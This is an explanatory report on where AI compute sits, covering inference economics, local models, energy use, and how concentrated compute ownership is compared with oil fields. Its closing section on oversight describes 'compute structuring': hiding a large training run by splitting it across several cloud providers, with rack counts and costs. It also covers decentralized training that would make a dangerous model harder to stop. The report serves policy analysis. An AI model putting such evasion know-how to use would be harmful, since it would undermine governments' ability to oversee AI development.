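Most AI inference probably runs outside the five largest campuses, but in other data centers rather than on personal devices. Phones and PCs together may have nearly as much theoretical computing capacity as all AI data centers, but a device with one user can't use most of its capacity to run a language model, and the best models don't fit on it.

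### The smallest machine that would do

A language model writes one token at a time. For each token, the chips read the model's parameters from memory and do arithmetic with them, so a machine needs enough memory to hold one copy of the model. Unlike the sites in a training run, copies that serve different users never have to exchange results, so a company can put one in Memphis and another in Melbourne without a special link.

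Memory needed = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers usually release models with 16 bits per parameter, and users can round the parameters to 4 bits to save memory. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan et al., 2025), a Stanford-led study, found that the rounding cut energy use at least threefold and lowered accuracy by about five percentage points.

| Open model | Parameters | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits | A machine that can hold the 4-bit version |
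|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 8 GB | 2 GB | iPhone 16 Pro (8 GB) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 billion | 240 GB | 60 GB | Top-end laptop with Apple's M4 Max chip (128 GB) |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 500 GB | Server with eight H100s (640 GB) |

At 16 bits per parameter, the smallest model would fill the phone's memory, and the largest would need four servers. Many laptops have only 16 GB of memory, too little for GPT-OSS-120B even at 4 bits.

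Epoch AI estimates the IT power of an H100 at about 1.45 kW, including its share of other equipment, so the eight-chip server needs about 12 kW. That is roughly a hundred-thousandth of Colossus 2's power. The leading closed models may be larger than Kimi K2.6, since their sizes are secret, but a model ten times its size would still fit in one of NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks at 4 bits.

### Why sharing a machine is cheaper

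Inference gathers in data centers mainly because one copy of a model can serve many people at once. The chips read the parameters from memory once and use them to calculate the next token for every user, a technique known as batching. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through the example of Kimi K2.6 on a GB200 rack, where each of B users sends 8,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back:

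Seconds per batch = the larger of (0.87 + 0.0005 × B) and (0.0015 × B)

The 0.87 seconds is the time to read 500 GB of parameters a thousand times, once per token of the answer, at 576 terabytes per second. Reading each user's stored conversation adds half a millisecond, and the arithmetic takes 1.5 milliseconds per user. The chips can read and calculate at the same time, so the total time depends only on the slower of the two.

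A single user would get an answer in 0.87 seconds, and 870 users at once would all get theirs in about 1.3 seconds. With 870 users, the rack therefore produces about 580 times as much text per second. Above 870 users, the rack's arithmetic speed becomes the limit, and adding more users only slows everyone down. Real racks are slower than this. Epoch AI cut its estimate of a rack's output by more than a third after comparing a fuller version of the model with 111 test runs.

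A laptop with one user can't benefit from batching in this way. But a single rack gets nearly all the benefit, so batching favors data centers over personal devices without favoring a gigawatt campus over a small site.

Chips also stay busier when many people share them. A laptop that runs an AI model for 15 minutes a day uses its AI capacity about 1% of the time. A cloud company can serve users in several time zones and run research jobs when demand is low, whether its chips are at one site or many.

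### Agents need more memory but can be farther away

An agent working through a large set of documents or code needs much more memory than a short chat, because the chips store intermediate results for every token to avoid recalculating them. For Kimi K2.6, these results take up about 280 MB for a conversation of 8,000 tokens and 4.5 GB for one of 128,000.

The eight-H100 server has 140 GB left after loading the model, enough for about 31 of the longer tasks at once, or four per chip. A GB200 rack has room for nearly 2,900, or 40 per chip. Most of the difference comes from spreading one copy of the model over 72 chips instead of eight, though the newer chips also have more memory. Large, tightly connected racks are therefore better suited to long tasks, and a small data center can install them too.

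Distance hardly matters for this work. At 35 tokens per second, the slowest speed Epoch AI assumes users will accept, a 1,000-token answer takes 29 seconds. Sending a signal from Sydney to Memphis and back, about 14,500 km each way, adds 0.15 seconds. A developer can therefore run agents wherever it has chips, even if most of its customers are on another continent.

### How developers divide their compute

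Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025, after giving more to research in 2024. For three other developers, Epoch AI has estimates of spending:

| Developer | Period | Research compute | Inference compute | Inference share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% |
| MiniMax | January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% |
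| Z.ai | January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% |

The two Chinese companies published their figures when they went public. Anthropic's figures come from press reports, and Epoch AI inferred the $2.7 billion from a reported gross margin of 40% on $4.5 billion of revenue. Research was still the larger part of Anthropic's compute bill in the first half of 2026.

More work could be spread out than the table shows, because some research compute is used to generate training data, which involves running a model the same way as for a customer.

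Frontier developers use less than half of the world's AI compute, and it isn't clear how the rest is split. According to Epoch AI, Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, whose customers both train and run models. Meta uses many of its chips to choose which ads and posts to show people, which is largely inference.

The five largest campuses have about 13.5% of the world's AI compute, which limits how much of the world's inference they can do. If half of all AI compute is used for inference, these campuses could do at most 27% of that inference, even if they did nothing else. If only 30% is used for inference, they could do at most 45%. Their actual share is probably well below either figure, since developers also use these campuses for training and experiments.

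### What a small data center can serve

The 28 MW building in Dalton, Georgia, with 12,750 NVIDIA B300s, gives an idea of what a small site can do. Epoch AI estimates that the roughly 48,000 Blackwell racks sold by the end of 2025 could produce 20 billion tokens per second from Kimi K2.6 if requests were short, or about 417,000 per rack. If Dalton's chips performed as well as those in the racks:

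Output = 12,750 ÷ 72 × 417,000 = about 74 million tokens per second

Epoch AI roughly estimates that all of Google's services together produce 130 million output tokens per second. A single small building running a trillion-parameter model could therefore produce more than half as much text as Google. With requests of 128,000 tokens, the building's output would fall to about 1.8 million tokens per second, enough for around 53,000 people or agents at a time.

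Some customers need a nearby site. Laws and contracts often require hospitals, banks and government agencies to keep certain data within a country or region. Distance also adds delay, and people notice a delay of 0.15 seconds in a spoken conversation or when a program suggests code as they type. Cloud companies meet these needs by offering models in many regions. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to Anthropic's Claude. Epoch AI estimates that Claude on such services brought in around $1 billion in 2025 and used about 10% of Anthropic's compute.

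These requirements spread compute across countries, but they don't always favor small sites. A law that keeps data in the United States still allows a company to process all of it in Memphis. A small country is more likely to have a small site, because its customers may not need anything larger.

### What local models can answer

Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested more than 20 local models on about a million questions. They count a model as local if it uses at most 20 billion parameters for each token. Nearly half the questions were prompts people had sent to ChatGPT, nearly half were reasoning problems, and the other 4% came from two difficult exams. On the chat prompts, a model succeeded if an AI judge rated its reply at least as good as that of Qwen3-235B, a much larger open model. The other questions had known answers, so a model succeeded if it answered correctly.

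GPT-OSS-120B, the best single model, succeeded on 71% of the questions, compared with 23% for the best local model of 2023. A system that always chose the right local model for each question would have succeeded on 88.7%.

Neither figure is a share of real requests. The 71% is a plain average of GPT-OSS-120B's scores on the four sets of questions:

(88.9 + 64.9 + 80.4 + 51.5) ÷ 4 = 71.4%

The exams therefore have half the weight despite being 4% of the questions. Weighting every question equally gives 76%, and the model scored 89% on the chat prompts alone.

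The 88.7% is harder to interpret because it counts a question as answered if any of the models got it right. One of the exams has ten options per question, so if 20 models guessed at random, at least one would be right 88% of the time. Real models know many of the answers and tend to make the same mistakes, so luck matters less than this example suggests, but a user would still need to know which model to believe. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for the share of reasoning problems that at least one local model solved, with 88% in the main text and 63% in an appendix table.

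The chat test can't show how far local models are behind the frontier. GPT-5 scored 82% on it, lower than GPT-OSS-120B, probably because most of the prompts were easy enough for both. The gap was larger on reasoning problems. On those that required a larger model, local models' success rate rose only from 8% in 2023 to 32% in 2025.

Smaller devices are slower and less accurate. On an iPhone 16 Pro, the 4-bit version of Qwen3-4B answered 38% of a sample of questions correctly and took 37 seconds per question. On an M4 Max, the same model answered 44.5% correctly and took 3.5 seconds per question.

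A 2026 revision of the study added 245 agent tasks. MiniMax-M2.5, an open model, completed 37.5% of the tasks at a computer terminal when it ran on an M4 Max and 39.7% when it ran on a server with eight H100s, but it took 11 times as long on the M4 Max. The test compares the same model on two machines, so it doesn't show how well a local agent would do against the best cloud agents.

### Does local inference save energy?

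Running the same model on a laptop chip usually takes more energy than running it in a data center. With Qwen3-8B, Saad-Falcon and colleagues got 2.3 times as many correct answers per joule from an NVIDIA B200 as from an M4 Max when each chip handled one question at a time. When the B200 handled 64 questions at once, it gave about 28 times as many.

That comparison covers only the chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, GPUs use about 40% of the power in AI data centers, so counting the whole facility would reduce the gap to about 11-fold. Counting the laptop's screen and other parts would widen it again.

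The study also simulated a day with 80 million requests and found that sending the easier ones to local models would cut energy use by 64%, assuming software chose correctly where to send each request 80% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that most of the saving comes from replacing one large model with several small ones. A cloud company could run the same small models in batches and probably save more.

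With Qwen3-4B, the iPhone used about 350 joules per question, against 840 for the M4 Max laptop, because it draws so little power while running the model.

### How long the frontier takes to reach a PC

In 2025, Epoch AI found that open models running on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier. Its analysis, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, used the best open models that fit on an RTX 5090, a gaming card that cost under $2,500. The card can run models with up to about 40 billion parameters, which take 20 GB at 4 bits per parameter. Epoch AI warns that the real lag may be longer because developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks.

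Part of the lag on personal devices is the wait for an open model of any size to match the best closed ones. Since January 2026, the best open models have been about four months behind, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Most of these open models are too large for a PC, and developers need more time to get similar performance from a small model.

Phones are further behind. Tunguz, an investor, calculates that it took 23 months for a model as good as GPT-4o, Google's Gemma 4 E4B, to run on a phone. The calculation relies on a single test of short programming problems, so Gemma may not match GPT-4o at much else.

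### How much capacity people own

It helps to separate the capacity of the chips people own, the share of requests those chips answer, and the share of valuable work they do. Only the first is easy to estimate, and even that depends on rough assumptions about what people have. The iPhone 16 Pro's AI processor can do 35 trillion operations per second. Suppose a billion phones and laptops are equally fast, and another 100 million PCs have graphics cards that average 150 trillion. In H100 equivalents:

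Phones and laptops = 1 billion × 35 ÷ 1,979 = about 18 million

PCs with graphics cards = 100 million × 150 ÷ 1,979 = about 8 million

The total is about 25 million H100e, equal to 70% of the roughly 36 million operating in the world's data centers. It would be 13 million with half as many devices and 51 million with twice as many.

Very little of this is usable for running language models, because a device with one user spends most of its time waiting for memory. The iPhone can read 60 GB per second, so with a 2 GB model it can produce at most 30 tokens per second. Each token takes about two operations per parameter:

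Operations used = 30 × 2 × 4 billion = 0.24 trillion per second

That is less than 1% of the processor's capacity. A data center would use the rest to process other people's requests, but a phone normally processes only its owner's.

If each of the billion phones and laptops produced text at that speed for ten minutes a day, together they would average about 210 million tokens per second. That is more than Epoch AI's estimate for Google, but only 1% of what the Blackwell racks sold by the end of 2025 could produce. The racks would also be running a model with 250 times as many parameters.

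### How much people use it

The share of requests processed on people's own devices is much harder to estimate, because a model running on a laptop doesn't have to contact any company that could count its users. Interest in local AI has clearly grown. Saad-Falcon and colleagues note that OpenClaw, a personal agent that runs on the user's computer, had over 131,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub by March 2026. Those stars don't measure local inference, though, because a star is only a bookmark and OpenClaw users can connect it to a model in the cloud.

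Data centers process so much text that local models would need a very large number of users to account for a noticeable share. Epoch AI cites an estimate that AI providers worldwide process about 5 billion tokens per second, including the text users send. One percent of that is 4.3 trillion tokens a day. At 9,000 tokens per request, local models would need 48 million people each making ten requests a day to match it. Built-in phone features could reach that many people, but requests to these features are often much shorter.

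Local machines probably handle a smaller share of the valuable work than of the requests. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, while free open models were only about four months behind the frontier. Many customers evidently thought that lead was worth paying for. Revenue is an imperfect measure, though, because it excludes the value of work that people do with free models on their own machines.

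### Will small models disperse AI?

People who expect AI to disperse point to falling prices. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score with frontier models has fallen 5- to 10-fold a year. If a task doesn't get harder, a model that can do it will eventually fit on a laptop and then a phone. A local model also works without an internet connection, keeps private data on the device and has no fee per request, so some people will prefer it even if a data center uses less energy.

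But the tasks people give AI are changing. *The Price of Progress* also finds that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks has depended on models that cost more to run. Demand for tokens is growing about 10-fold a year by Epoch AI's rough estimate, while the capacity to produce them with a fixed model grows 3.4-fold. Data centers' capacity for agent work grew faster, by 4.6-fold in the most recent year Epoch AI measured, still less than half the growth in demand.

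If the shortage continues, Epoch AI expects access to the best models to become more expensive and everyday users to move to smaller ones. That could lead more people to run AI locally, but small models are also cheap to run in batches in a data center. Saad-Falcon and colleagues warn that rising memory prices may delay when larger models can run on personal devices.

Local models could take over most requests without reducing data centers' workload much. Suppose 90% of requests are chats of 9,000 tokens each and the other 10% are agent tasks of a million tokens each. In every ten requests, the nine chats would use 81,000 tokens in total and the agent task would use a million. If people moved every chat to their own devices, data centers would lose 90% of their requests but only 7.5% of their tokens. They would lose an even smaller share of their computing work if the agents used larger models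 than the chats did.

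## Is AI compute a point-source resource like oil, and is it becoming more so?

AI compute is like a point-source resource mainly in who owns it, and less in where it is located. The largest campus has about the same share of the world's AI compute as the largest oil field has of the world's oil, but companies can choose where to put chips, whereas oil's location depends on geology. On current plans, the largest site's share will probably fall by early 2028, even as a few companies control more of the total.

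### What makes a resource point-source

*The Varieties of Resource Experience* (Isham, Woolcock and colleagues, 2005) defines a point-source resource as one that comes from "a narrow geographic or economic base". Its examples are oil, minerals and plantation crops such as bananas. Diffuse exports, such as rice and wheat, come from many small family farms. The paper puts coffee and cocoa in a separate category because both plantations and smallholders grow them.

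Le Billon's *The Geography of “Resource Wars”* adds capital and labor to the definition. Point resources occupy small areas and need expensive equipment but few workers, while diffuse resources cover large areas and can employ many people. The same mineral can therefore be either. Diamonds in riverbeds are diffuse because people can dig them up with simple tools over a wide area, while diamonds in volcanic rock are a point resource because they require a mine. Isham and colleagues, however, list all diamonds as point-source.

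The distinction matters politically because a state can easily control a resource that comes from a few places. A government with oil money needs less tax from its citizens, so it has less reason to answer to them. It can also use the money to buy off or repress critics. Isham and colleagues add that elites who control such a resource may resist new industries, whose workers and owners would become rivals for power. Plantations can have a similar effect, because workers who depend on a landowner find it harder to organize than farmers with their own plots.

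Le Billon applies the distinction to war. Rebels can loot diffuse resources, but to profit from an oil field they usually have to take over the state or secede from it. In Angola's civil war, the government kept the offshore oil while the UNITA rebels sold diamonds from fields too scattered for the army to hold. Le Billon presents this as a tendency that depends on local history.

### How good the evidence is

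Isham and colleagues sorted 90 developing countries by their two leading exports in 1985 and compared the growth of their GDP per person:

| Main exports | Countries | Growth per year, 1957–74 | Growth per year, 1975–97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufactures | 9 | 3.6% | 4.6% |
| Diffuse | 18 | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Point-source | 45 | 3.1% | 0.5% |
| Coffee and cocoa | 18 | 1.7% | 0.1% |

Point-source exporters grew faster than diffuse exporters before the commodity shocks of the 1970s and much more slowly afterward. Isham and colleagues propose that weak institutions left point-source exporters unable to cope with the shocks. To test this, they compared exports with six ratings of institutions in 62 to 66 countries, controlling for income, schooling, region and other factors. Countries that relied more on point-source exports scored worse on all six. An increase in reliance about as large as the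 difference between Angola and Cameroon was associated with a rule-of-law rating 0.39 points lower, more than half a standard deviation. Diffuse exports had no significant relationship with any of the ratings.

A serious criticism is that the causation could run the other way. A badly governed country may fail to develop manufacturing, which leaves oil and minerals as a larger share of its exports. Isham and colleagues call this the weak link in their argument, but they think it explains less of the difference between types of natural resource. That reply is only partly convincing. Their index measures each category's share of trade, so a country whose farm exports collapse under bad government will score as more dependent on oil even if it produces no more oil than before.

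The finding also depends heavily on the statistical controls. Without them, point-source and diffuse exporters had the same average rule-of-law rating, −0.40, and no differences between types of resource exporter were significant. *When does natural resource abundance lead to a resource curse?* names two well-known exceptions, Botswana and Indonesia, which are point-source economies that avoided the usual failure of growth. The theory is a reason to worry about resources that a few people can control, but it can't predict what AI will do to any particular country.

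### Comparing a campus with an oil field and a copper mine

Colossus 2 dominates AI compute about as much as the largest single sources of oil and copper dominate theirs:

| Largest source | Its capacity or output | World total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (AI compute) | 1.5 million H100e | About 36 million H100e | 4.1% |
| Ghawar, Saudi Arabia (oil) | 3.8 million barrels a day | About 100 million barrels a day | 3.8% |
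| Escondida, Chile (copper) | 1.3 million tonnes a year | About 23 million tonnes a year | 5.7% |

The figures for Ghawar are from 2019, when Saudi Aramco disclosed how much output the field could sustain, and those for Escondida are from the year to June 2025. Colossus 2's share could be from 3% to 7%, so the ranking of the three is unreliable.

The comparison also overstates oil's concentration relative to compute's, because it counts Ghawar, which is about 280 km long, as one site. Under Epoch AI's 10 km rule for data centers, Ghawar would be many sites, each with a much smaller share.

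A campus also needs a lot of capital but few permanent workers. When Meta announced Hyperion as a $10 billion project in December 2024, it promised about 500 permanent jobs, or one for every $20 million. Building the campus takes thousands of people, but most leave when it is finished.

Ownership of AI compute is far more concentrated than ownership of oil. Saudi Aramco, the largest oil company, produces around a tenth of the world's oil, while Google alone owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The supply of chips is even more concentrated. NVIDIA's chips account for over 60% of all AI compute, according to Epoch AI. That share alone would put the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for chip designers above 3,600. NVIDIA influences which customers get its chips first, though it doesn't control how customers use them.

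AI compute may be more like bananas than oil. A plantation crop can grow in many places and still count as point-source, because a few landowners control it. Similarly, five companies own most AI compute, even though most of it is outside the five largest campuses.

### Companies can move compute, but not quickly

Le Billon notes that extraction, unlike manufacturing, "cannot be relocated". Data centers are more like factories in this respect. OpenAI considered expanding at Abilene and then chose other locations, whereas an oil company has to extract oil where the field is. A campus needs land and a very large power supply, but many places can offer both.

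Chips also wear out or become obsolete. Large cloud companies generally depreciate their servers over five or six years. Servers and networking equipment make up about two thirds of a campus's cost, and each time an owner replaces them, it can put the new equipment somewhere else. The buildings and power lines stay behind, which gives the owner a reason to reuse the site, but they are the smaller part of the investment.

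A campus's importance declines much faster than an oil field's. Ghawar has produced oil since 1951 and is still the largest field. Colossus 1 had the most compute of any site in 2024, but it stopped growing, and its share of the world total halved in the first 11 months of 2026.

In the short run, compute is less mobile than this suggests. A company can redirect a customer's request to another data center in a fraction of a second, but only if that data center has spare chips. Replacing Colossus 2 would take about 4% of the world's AI compute, and a new gigawatt campus takes well over a year to build. An attack or a long power failure at Colossus 2 would therefore hurt its users for months, much as the loss of a big oil field would.

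Mobility also changes the politics. An oil company has to accept a government's terms or give up the oil, while a data center company can threaten to build elsewhere. Local governments often offer tax breaks to attract data centers, and Crusoe has a tax abatement agreement for its Goodnight campus. A state that gives up tax revenue to get a campus does not depend on it for income the way an oil state depends on oil. That could change if AI replaced so many workers that governments came to depend on AI companies for most of their revenue. They would then need their citizens' taxes less, as Isham and colleagues describe in oil states.

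### The largest site's share in early 2028

The largest site in early 2028 will probably be bigger than Colossus 2 is now but have a smaller share of the world's AI compute. Estimating that share requires the site's planned capacity and a growth rate for the world's total compute.

It isn't clear which site will be the largest. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected Hyperion to have 3.7 million H100e on January 1, 2028, but its power plants are now not due until the end of that year. Epoch AI expected the next largest, the data center company QTS's campus in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, to have 3.5 million H100e in November 2027. That campus may be late too, because its first stage should have put it among the five largest sites by now. If it is delayed past March 2028, the largest sites will be Goodnight and Stargate UAE, with about 2.0 million H100e each. But Fairwater Wisconsin is due to have 4.5 million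 H100e in the second quarter of 2028, and it would be the largest if Microsoft finished a little early.

March 31, 2028, is 16 months after the end of November 2026, when the world had about 36 million H100e, so:

World compute = 36 million × 2^(16 ÷ doubling time in months)

| World doubling time | World compute (H100e) | Share of a site with 2.0 million | With 3.5 million | With 4.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
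| 7 months | 176 million | 1.1% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| 8.7 months (latest measured rate) | 129 million | 1.6% | 2.7% | 3.5% |
| 12 months | 91 million | 2.2% | 3.9% | 5.0% |
| 18 months | 67 million | 3.0% | 5.3% | 6.8% |

Colossus 2, the largest site today, has a 4.1% share of total compute. If total compute keeps growing at the latest measured rate, the largest site's share will fall no matter which site leads. If total compute doubles every 12 months, that share will rise only if Fairwater Wisconsin is ready early. If it doubles every 18 months, the share will rise if either Fairwater Wisconsin or Cedar Rapids is ready.

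The share depends most on how fast the world's compute grows. Lengthening the world's doubling time from 7 months to 18 raises the share 2.6-fold, while going from the smallest site to the largest raises it 2.3-fold. If Cedar Rapids is on time, the largest site's compute will have doubled every 13 months since November 2026, so its share will rise only if the world's compute takes longer than that to double. This threshold doesn't depend on the estimate of 36 million H100e, which affects the share today and the share in 2028 by the same factor. We can therefore be more confident about the direction of the change than about either share.

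The highest shares in the table are also the least likely. A shortage of chips or money that slowed the growth of global AI compute to a doubling every 18 months would probably delay the largest campuses too, unless their owners outbid everyone else for the remaining chips.

The result is similar for the five largest sites. If Cedar Rapids, Goodnight, Stargate UAE, Colossus 2 and New Carlisle all meet their projections, they will have about 11 million H100e combined. At the latest measured growth rate, that would be 8.6% of the world total, down from 13.5% now.

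This would reverse the rise since 2024. The largest site's compute grew 3.3-fold a year until 2026, and another 16 months at that pace would bring it to about 7 million H100e, far more than any site in the projections. To keep a 4.1% share of world compute while the world total grows at its current rate, the largest site would need 5.3 million H100e.

A new project could still change the result, because SpaceXAI took only about 16 months to get Colossus 2 from cleared land to a gigawatt of facility power. But plans have more often slipped or shrunk. In April 2026, for example, Epoch AI projected 4.2 million H100e for Stargate Shackelford, and it has since cut that to 3.6 million.

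### Training, inference and ownership

Training resembles a point-source resource only for the very largest runs. A handful of sites may be big enough for the next largest run, while hundreds could train a model with 10^26 operations. If runs grow faster than campuses, fewer single sites will be large enough, but companies can then link several. Large-scale training is therefore likely to spread to more places but not to many more companies.

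Inference is the use of AI compute that least resembles oil. Any site with a few racks can serve a leading model, and companies with customers in different countries have a reason to use many sites. But little inference seems to run on people's own devices, so control over it is concentrated even though the sites are spread out. Nothing suggests that inference is moving to the largest campuses, and if their share of all compute falls, the largest share of inference they could handle will fall too.

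Ownership of compute already fits the definition well and is becoming more concentrated, with the share of the five largest owners rising from 63% to 71% in less than two years. Use of compute is concentrating too. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025 while the world's tripled, so OpenAI's share rose by about a third. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, while the world's compute capacity is growing 2.6-fold. Because chips do more calculation per dollar each year, the two companies' compute is probably growing even faster than their spending. Ownership figures would not show this trend, because neither company owns most of the chips it uses.

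### Is concentration good or bad?

People who want governments to oversee AI often see large campuses as an advantage, because officials can find them, inspect them and switch them off. People who worry about a few companies or governments gaining too much power prefer compute to be spread out. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) take both concerns seriously and distinguish "distributed" training, in which one company coordinates several sites, from "decentralised" training, in which many people contribute machines and nobody is in charge.

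Decentralized training would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Today, even someone who downloads a powerful open model needs specialized chips to run it at scale, and most of those are in large data centers where a government can intervene. In a true peer-to-peer network, if one machine shut down, the others could reorganize and carry on. No training network is fully decentralized, but Kryś and colleagues point out that some developers aim for this.

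Both kinds of training could also help a developer hide a large run by dividing it among several cloud companies, so that none of them sees its full size. Kryś and colleagues call this "compute structuring". Cloud companies could look for groups of chips that regularly exchange data, but they would have to share information with one another. These exchanges are also hard to spot. INTELLECT-1's machines exchanged results only once every 38 minutes, and a developer could make the gaps longer or less regular.

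This is a realistic concern. A run of 10^26 operations needs about 22,000 H100e for 90 days, or about 33,000 if the developer splits the run across eight groups of chips, which is less efficient. Each of eight cloud companies would then receive an order for about 23 of NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks, which is large but not extraordinary. The run would cost $100 million to $200 million at typical rental prices. A run of 10^25 operations would need only two or three racks at each company and cost a tenth as much.

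Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study how governments can oversee compute, take a more reassuring view in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. They argue that only around a dozen companies own enough compute for frontier models, however many sites they spread it over. Governments could track those companies' chip purchases and ask cloud companies to share information about large customers. Linking distant sites also requires major fiber construction, which is hard to hide.

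Their argument depends on ownership rather than location, and ownership has become more concentrated. But it also depends on frontier training continuing to need far more compute than small companies can get. That assumption looks weaker now that most of Anthropic's 2026 models have taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Transformer adds that a shift toward reinforcement learning could let developers do more training without huge sites or new fiber.

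The case against concentration resembles Isham and colleagues' argument about oil. A resource that is easy for a regulator to inspect is also easy for a government to seize, or for its owners to use against everyone else. Kryś and colleagues suggest that cheap models under collective ownership could help keep people and countries from losing economic and political power. Decentralized training could also use private data, such as conversations or car sensor readings, without its owners having to give it to an AI company.

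So far, these benefits are mostly hopes. By mid-2025, the most prominent startups working on decentralized training had raised about $145 million in total, according to Kryś and colleagues. Anthropic now spends that much on compute and infrastructure in less than two days. Large companies can also adopt any method that works well, so Kryś and colleagues expect these companies to stay ahead. They also expect export controls on chips to remain useful. They don't take a side on whether decentralization is good overall, but they think governments may not need to intervene if decentralized models stay well behind the frontier and society has time to develop defenses.

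Concerns about visibility and concentrated power conflict less than they seem to, because visibility depends mostly on the size of sites and power mostly on who controls them. A large campus housing chips from several independent owners would be easy to inspect without giving one company control of all the chips. Companies are instead moving toward a larger number of linked sites without increasing the number of owners.
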